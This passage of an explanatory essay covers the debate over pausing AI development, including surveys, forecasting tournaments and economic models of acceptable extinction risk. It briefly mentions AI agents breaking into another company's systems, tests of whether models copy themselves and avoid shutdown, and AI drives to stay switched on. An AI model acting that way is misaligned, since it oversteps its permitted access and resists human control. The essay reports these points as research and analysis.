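Nora Belrose opposed all of these. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argues that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing their ideas on real models, and that a pause would leave them with outdated models. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, that performance would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause, and companies could then make a sudden leap in capability. At that rate, chips would improve by only about 15% in six months,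 so this argument applies mainly to long pauses.

Belrose also puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. The March letter had put it on the developers. Scientists had split in the same way over gain-of-function research.

Matthew Barnett was more worried about how a pause would end. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date. His example was Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. He doubted that companies required to prove a model was not hiding its intentions could do so in six months, or even in decades. He classed the 2014 gain-of-function pause among the moratoria that governments soon lifted, but the partial ban of 2026 suggests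 that even those may come back.

Even a single author's support for a pause could depend on its details. *We're Not Ready*, another post on the forum, expresses hope for one kind of moratorium but says a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. Rob Bensinger was much less particular. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, he calls even a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea, though insufficient, and says he would accept almost any design that stopped progress towards AI smarter than people.

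Manheim concluded afterwards that many opponents had argued against something the supporters were not proposing. Belrose had also convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If so, better evidence should bring the two sides together, and experts could in time settle much of the question. But the participants came from one movement and probably shared more values than AI researchers in general. The replies to the March letter, especially those of Gebru and her colleagues, contained deeper disagreements about whose interests matter and who should be heard.

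### What signatures can show

Supporters of a pause often cite such lists as evidence of what experts think, but the lists count only the people who signed, not those who declined. Fifteen hundred professors might be most of those who read the letter or a small fraction, and the institute's figure does not show how many of them worked on AI. People who agree with a petition are also much more likely to sign it. The May statement has the same problem, and its signatories included a constitutional lawyer and a former president of Estonia.

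Even the number of signatories is uncertain. Before the institute began checking names, pranksters added false ones to the March letter, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute's own page shows 31,810 signatures, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication.

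Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, also asked signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 of the earliest, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but, like others, signed because he wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The responses show that people could sign the letter without endorsing a pause. The paper cannot show how common these views were, because about three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute and it has not been peer reviewed.

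A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. LeCun did not sign the letter because he thought it was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, signed only the May statement. According to Meyer, Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google, which he left shortly before the statement appeared.

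The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023 to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously, and a few hundred verified names are enough for that. After the statement, it was hard to maintain that only outsiders feared extinction from AI. But finding out what proportion of researchers share this fear, or how many of them favour a pause, requires putting the same questions to a representative sample, including people who would never sign a petition.

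## Surveys and experiments on why experts disagree about AI risk

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, in the largest effort so far to learn what the field as a whole thinks. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and their answers vary enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two experiments to test whether people who disagree about AI risk would come closer to agreement after debating it at length, but their views barely changed.

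### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 responses in October 2023, from about 15% of those invited. Nearly all its questions repeated those of 2016 and 2022 so that readers could compare the answers over time. AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in several wordings, including one in which 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

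Many of the respondents thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were plausible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, reports that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

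AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
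| Response rate | about 15% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| The same risk, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | by 2047 | by 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | by 2116 | by 2098 |

The median risk estimate doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median directly from 5% to 10%.

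For a government that wants to follow expert advice, the spread of answers is a bigger problem than the average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the essayist Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the answers from December 2024 were at 1% or below and another quarter were at 25% or above. Researchers plainly disagree on this question, but they agree on several others, so his conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" goes too far.

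The last two rows of the table suggest another reason for caution. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job, yet respondents put the two events 56 years apart. The survey report does not establish why the difference is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the framing of questions affects answers across expert surveys, and adds that no expert has a track record of predicting this event. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast before they read the question.

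AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. This question comes closest to asking about a pause, but because it concerned the global pace, respondents did not have to consider whether reckless developers would overtake careful ones. Support for an actual pause might therefore be lower than 34%, at least if it bound only some developers.

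The sample has gaps as well. Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not respond, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust it is. The survey is much better evidence than a petition, but the low response rate still leaves plenty of room for error.

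In a newer and much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently citing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Opinion may well have shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but the poll is too small, and too different from the AI Impacts survey, to measure by how much.

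### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of about 340 computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy specialists to learn how well they forecast, which a one-off survey cannot show. It has surveyed them regularly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these monthly surveys, whose forecasts the institute can later check against events. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

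These experts disagree about how dangerous AI will be and also about what it will be able to do, which makes agreement on the risks unlikely. In 2025 they were asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less.

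In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. This reversed the pattern in the institute's earlier work, where superforecasters had usually expected slower progress than AI experts. For the end of 2026, the two groups gave almost identical forecasts of the length of task AI could complete at that success rate, at 3.4 and 3.5 hours.

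In late spring, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Drawing on the institute's polling, Bloomberg wrote that AI will "probably not" kill everyone but called the odds disturbingly high, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of the article.

Summaries of such panels may misstate the results. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who compared this with the full report said the announcement had probably misreported these answers.

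### Familiarity with safety research

One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments for worrying about AI. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

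Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. Those in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, because it would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group generally wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

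He also tested whether respondents knew terms from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

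Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His data fit that explanation, but they fit self-selection at least as well, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary than people who think the danger is imaginary. Not knowing the vocabulary also doesn't show that sceptics are uninformed about AI, just as astronomers aren't uninformed about the planets because they probably know fewer astrological terms than believers in astrology do.

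The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The ten or so safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for the academics, and they knew the terms far better. These differences alone could produce a correlation of roughly this size, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

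An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether sceptics merely lacked the arguments. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If sceptics had only lacked the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. However, a few minutes of reading is little time to learn the arguments, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

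Who attends an event can affect survey answers far more than what they hear there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to the wording and the two years between the surveys.

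### Two attempts to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute gave sceptics much longer to consider the arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, later joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

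The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. It could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so it rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what other participants would say, which gave each side a reason to understand the other.

The tournament's participants argued for four months with money at stake. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it about eight times higher, at 3%, according to the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Individual estimates of the extinction risk ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end and a few people who answered zero.

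The institute followed this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Of the 22 participants, those concerned about AI risk were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The concerned group's median estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, likewise note that months of structured discussion brought little convergence.

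This result counts against the simplest version of the ignorance explanation, because the sceptics' median estimate rose by only two hundredths of a percentage point after they had heard the case for concern from people who knew it well. It doesn't show that the sceptics were right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their forecasts. From these estimates, the institute expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

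Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and becomes ten times as worried after an alarming test reaches 1.2%, still almost 19 points below the concerned group. That is a large change for the sceptic, but it hardly narrows the gap. An event would bring the two sides together only if it convinced sceptics that their estimates had been at least a hundred times too low, or convinced the concerned group that most of the danger had passed.

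The groups were much closer on a broader question. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could go badly wrong, and mainly doubted that the damage would be total and happen this century. Someone who expects the harm to come slowly has much less reason to want a pause now.

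### Predictions or values

Koçak and colleagues studied what kinds of claim the disagreement rests on by using several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They sorted the premises behind each conclusion into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to fill in at least one premise the speaker had not stated.

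Existential risk was the most polarised topic. The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about it and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. But the speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will develop and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as spam filters have with spam, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

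This result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration and with David Manheim's conclusion from the 2023 forum debate on a pause. But the study covers only arguments about how dangerous AI is, not about the downsides of a pause. Speakers leave value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the result also depends on how accurately the models filled them in. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers, which helps, but they too could only infer what a speaker left out.

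Most of the evidence that would settle this kind of disagreement does not exist yet, and some of it would come too late to be useful. The best available substitute is to check who has been right about AI so far.

### Who predicted AI progress better

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute assessed forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions. It found no relationship between how accurate participants had been and how worried they were about long-term risk. Their track records therefore gave governments no reason to put more weight on the risk estimates of either the worried participants or the sceptics.

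However, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at three standard tests of AI models and at whether a model would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Models reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

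More recent forecasts have had the same fault. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result suits him, although he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.

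These errors weaken one argument for scepticism, that there is plenty of time because AI will advance slowly. They are weaker evidence about the risk itself, because a forecaster can be wrong about when a model will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people will keep it under control. Nor do accurate forecasts show that the company heads who predicted progress best can judge its dangers, and they have the most to gain from continuing.

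### What researchers agree on

Experts agree much more on questions other than the probability of extinction. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Some who call the dangers overstated apparently still want colleagues to study them.

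Researchers also agree more about the dangers of misuse than about the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though a researcher could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

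*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Late in 2025, 272 experts from various countries rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the other surveys, which helps explain why its results sound more alarming. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough, about what a single severe hurricane can cost.

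The same experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. These findings do not settle who may order a pause, but the experts did not expect either companies or governments to manage the risks alone.

There is some agreement on recursive self-improvement as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to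 explosive growth. This might be because company researchers see unreleased models that academics do not, but company researchers also work in places where people expect rapid progress and profit from it.

### Whether new evidence has narrowed the gap

In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. By 2024, that date had moved up to 2042. Estimates of the danger still vary widely. The median rose in the latest survey, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. AI Impacts collected those answers more than a year and a half before the security incidents of summer 2026.

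Since then, people who were already worried about AI risk have become more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Most people in the AI safety community still expect such dangers to be years away. Some sceptics have partly changed their minds, while others still reject the premises. If the people who were already worried shift their views further than the sceptics do, the gap between them can grow even though both groups are becoming more worried.

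The most influential new evidence came from METR on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This bears directly on the forecasts that divide the two sides. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report because, it said, competitors could use it to speed up their own research. One sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Outside experts can't settle a factual disagreement while one of the companies concerned decides how much of the data they may see.

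## The argument that expert risk estimates cannot settle the decision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude from the disagreement among experts that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, however well qualified the forecaster (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them in their own decisions, but they object when a government restricts AI development because of a number that it cannot justify to the people it restricts.

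### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think none of the three works for forecasts of the risk of extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a comparison group that statisticians call a reference class. Changing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

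A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one happens from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded. They can also calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would lose control.

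That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think amounts to guessing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the more worried AI experts gave risk estimates at least a hundred times as high as those of the less worried superforecasters. Participants also explained their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly the sort of speculation anyone might engage in.

The paper argues that a forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events can be trusted. It imagines two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The first is plainly better, but under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that their scores would show this. Under another,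 it would take about a trillion.

Those totals are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so either can score better by luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so about events with a chance below 1% would matter. A contest limited to rare events could therefore identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, but it would not show that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to predicting human extinction.

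Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess too high than too low. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because, they say, advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so must defend them. This rule about the burden of proof doesn't follow from anything they show about forecasting.

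The last premise is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on extinction forecasts. Much of the argument depends on this premise. Without it, a shaky estimate would only be weak evidence, and governments often have to act on weak evidence.

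The argument also does not apply to some pauses, such as one that begins when testers find a dangerous ability in a particular model. Narayanan and Kapoor are even happy for governments to use forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because these can soon be checked against events.

### Policies that help under any estimate

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, advises governments on what to do instead. It argues that experts are unlikely to agree, because the two camps have different worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. It argues that compromise is unlikely to work either, because protecting against one danger can make another worse. For example, confining powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite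 effects.

They therefore prefer what they call "no regret" policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. A long pause would fail this test because it would do a great deal of harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

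The Knight Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* considers a restriction more extraordinary, and so in need of a stronger justification, if it anticipates harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper accepts that AI creates real risks of misuse, that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that limiting access to the most advanced models might help for a while. But it argues that a restriction would help for a few months at most, because models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. It favours strengthening society's defences instead, although it admits that the US government has done little of this so far.

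By these criteria, a pause that Congress enacts is less extraordinary than one that a president orders under emergency powers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July also weakens the first two objections, at least for restrictions on similar agents, because the harm has already happened and the company that ran the agents was directly responsible for them.

### The replies

If the risk cannot be estimated, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim also compares how likely extinction is under different policies, without a reference class or accepted theory to support it. Their main reason is that a few tightly controlled systems would be single points of failure, but the forecasters they criticise also give reasons for their estimates.

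In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for robust policies, ones that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. A government that was equally unsure in both directions would also ask whether those policies were enough if the risk was high. *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and recommends promoting competition and open models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so promoting open models also relies on the danger being small.

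Waiting for better evidence is also a choice with consequences. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and there is no data on unprecedented disasters until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper et al. also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The paper recommends that governments treat a lack of evidence as a reason to make companies produce some. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour rules of that kind, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest, though neither makes a case for a pause.

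*Radical Optionality* likewise warns that deep uncertainty tempts governments to delay, although delay has its own risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the case for keeping options open compelling only for those who accept a few assumptions, including a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Even this modest strategy therefore depends on a rough judgement of probability.

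Forecasters defend their numbers by arguing that everybody in this debate makes predictions, but people understand words such as "negligible" and "urgent" very differently, and no later event can prove such words wrong. A forecaster who gives a number lets others check it, and can revise it openly as news comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Some commentators were still predicting that Russia would not invade.

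Numerical estimates can also mislead. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Forecasters who predict an invasion learn within months whether they were right, while those who estimate the risk of extinction can be held accountable only for their answers to nearer-term questions. Explicit probabilities make it easier to see where people disagree and whether they change their minds, but this doesn't make long-range estimates reliable.

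Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk offers one more argument for waiting before building. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements removed the doubt. They also consider the risk of an AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals speculative. If research could show whether that danger is real, there is some reason to do the research before building such systems. They might answer, as Nora Belrose did in the 2023 forum debate, that researchers learn most from systems that already exist.

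### What an agreed estimate would leave open

Even if every expert accepted the same figures, a government would still have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a delay. The following example is invented. A government decides to pause if

*reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > cost of delay*

Two ministers can agree on every fact about AI and still vote differently on a pause. If all the experts agree that a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the pause is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. One minister believes it would be 50 times as bad. She expects the pause to prevent half as much harm as the delay would cause (0.01 × 50 = 0.5), so she votes against it. Her colleague believes a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad. He expects the pause to prevent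 five times as much harm as the delay would cause, so he votes for it.

The facts still matter. If new research shows that the pause would reduce the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, the second minister gets 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 and should change his vote. Experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a government can't ignore who is right. The surveys mostly measure expert opinion on how large the risk is, but this rule requires an estimate of how much a pause would reduce it.

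There is no neutral way to choose the multiple. Some people count only those alive today. Others also count everyone who might ever have been born, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny reduction in risk seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because eternal happiness outweighs any doubt.

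### How much risk extra wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to derive the trade-off between wealth and survival from common economic assumptions. In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% figure and chose the 10% figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He then asked how long a society that cares about both wealth and survival should keep the AI running.

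The 10% gain from another year of AI is ten times the 1% danger, so running it is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. For an average American today, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less, and when it reaches ten they should switch the AI off.

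When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

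The danger matters just as much in this model. If it is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of gain to danger drops to five, which is below six, and people should never switch the AI on. That holds for all three values of γ that Jones tried.

In the second model, people face the danger only once, at the moment they adopt the AI. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction at which adopting it would still be worthwhile:

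| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because well-being has an upper limit however much people consume. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, since a lower chance of dying from disease offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. Giving future people much more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones did this with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not lengthen lives, but rose from 30% to 91% if it did.

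Jones doesn't offer any of these percentages as advice. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he notes that many people would find extinction worse and so accept less risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has made AI less dangerous, which is the main purpose of a pause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same kind of formula, with the caveat that the formula takes an individual's attitude to consumption and applies it to humanity's willingness to risk its own existence. No survey or experiment on consumption can show that this step is right.

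The models are also relevant to who should decide, because people differ in what they stand to gain. Poor people would benefit more from extra consumption than rich people, so they might reasonably accept more risk. Jones told Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. If their companies decide whether to pause, everyone else is exposed to a level of risk that suits the entrepreneurs.

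Some conclusions hold across a wide range of risk estimates. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, found that in most scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income a year on making AI safer, even without counting future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. But if his other baseline assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk over the next decade is below about a quarter of 1%, so a government that believed the lowest estimates would spend nothing.

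### Knowledge and authority

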